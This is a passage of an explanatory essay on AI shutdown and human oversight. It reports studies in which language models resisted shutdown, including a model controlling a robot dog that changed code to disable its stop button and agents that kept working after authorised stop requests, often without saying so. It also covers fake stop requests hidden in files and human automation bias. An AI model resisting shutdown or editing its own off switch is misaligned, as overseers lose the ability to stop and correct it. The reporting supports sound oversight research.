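Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the test and counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs when it had no instructions on how to respond to a shutdown, and in 84% when it was instructed to allow one. Compliance rose to 100% with the clearer instructions that Thorstad cites, which put shutdown ahead of the maths, even when the researchers told the model they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. The researchers concluded that the model had been trying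 to finish its task, not to survive.

A commenter on the post thought this explanation missed the point, because wanting to finish a task is already the incentive to avoid shutdown that worried Soares and colleagues. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed that incentive without removing it. Palisade's own clarified instructions also reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't end it in every model. The two explanations lead to different predictions about future systems, but for an operator today, a robot that disables its off switch is just as hard to stop whether it does so to finish a task or to preserve itself.

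Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, tested whether a language model controlling a robot dog would resist being shut down. The model saw through the dog's camera and had the task of patrolling. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down. In 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model acted to prevent the shutdown after seeing a person press the button, for example by changing the relevant code. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer, but it still happened in simulation. Ten physical trials are too few to tell whether the model resists less often on a real robot than in simulation.

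The button in the demonstration also had a design fault unrelated to the model's motives, because it worked through software that the model could edit. The Machinery Regulation would not allow this in a commercial product, since nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. A button that cut power to the legs would have worked whatever the model did, though a heavier robot might then fall on someone.

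Newer models mostly stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings of programming and other computer work and gave the recordings to seven recent models, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work, and the worst result for a single model was 11.7%. Some carried on even after the signature check had succeeded. The reasons they gave included doubts about the request and that the work was nearly done. One model treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

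Without the signature check, resistance mostly rose, in one case from 0% to 23%. Usually the model kept working without refusing, so an operator watching only for refusals would have missed the resistance. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in the files the models were reading. One model obeyed 26 of 32, while another ignored all the fake requests but was also among the worst at obeying real ones.

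Not every machine should always stop when told to. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response may vary with them. A software agent that halts whenever a file contains an instruction to stop is easy to sabotage. A robot moving slowly around a warehouse should stop for anyone and check their authority before it restarts, because a needless stop wastes only a few minutes, while ignoring a stop command could kill someone.

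### Why human overseers fail

A stop button only helps if someone presses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Some tried to help, but none pressed the marked button next to him, and he died ten days later. An escalator is about the easiest machine to oversee, because the danger is visible and anyone may stop it.

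Stopping is also rare when AI systems cause harm. Perez had two language models classify reports of such incidents, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 reports he kept. Where a stop would have been possible, physical harms mostly continued because there was no technical means of stopping the system. Economic and social harms more often continued because the legal authority to stop it was missing.

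People who have the means and authority to overrule a machine may trust it too much to do so. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight. Those with a computer aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while those without one missed about 3% of the same events. Experts make this mistake too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the supplied rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

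Human oversight can fail when designers rely on an overseer who isn't paying attention, as a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. According to federal investigators, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But few people can watch a car drive itself correctly for hours and still be ready to act within seconds.

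An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as a cure-all. Article 14 of the Act requires designers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak remedy. For remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second person helps only if both people check separately, which doesn't happen when two nurses each assume that the other has looked at a robot's pill schedule.

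Giving overseers practice with failures is more promising. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A hospital could test its overseers the same way, by having a robot occasionally propose a wrong pill that it would never hand over. Overseers also need enough time to step in, so a robot should pause before any step that nobody can undo. When there is no time to pause, as in Tempe, the machine needs an automatic protection that doesn't depend on the overseer.

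Perez wants several parties to have the power to stop an AI system, with fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that homeland security officials could order a shutdown if a model put lives or the economy at risk. If the model was controlling thousands of robots at the time, some would be carrying patients or crossing roads. Every robot would need a way to reach a safe position without the model.
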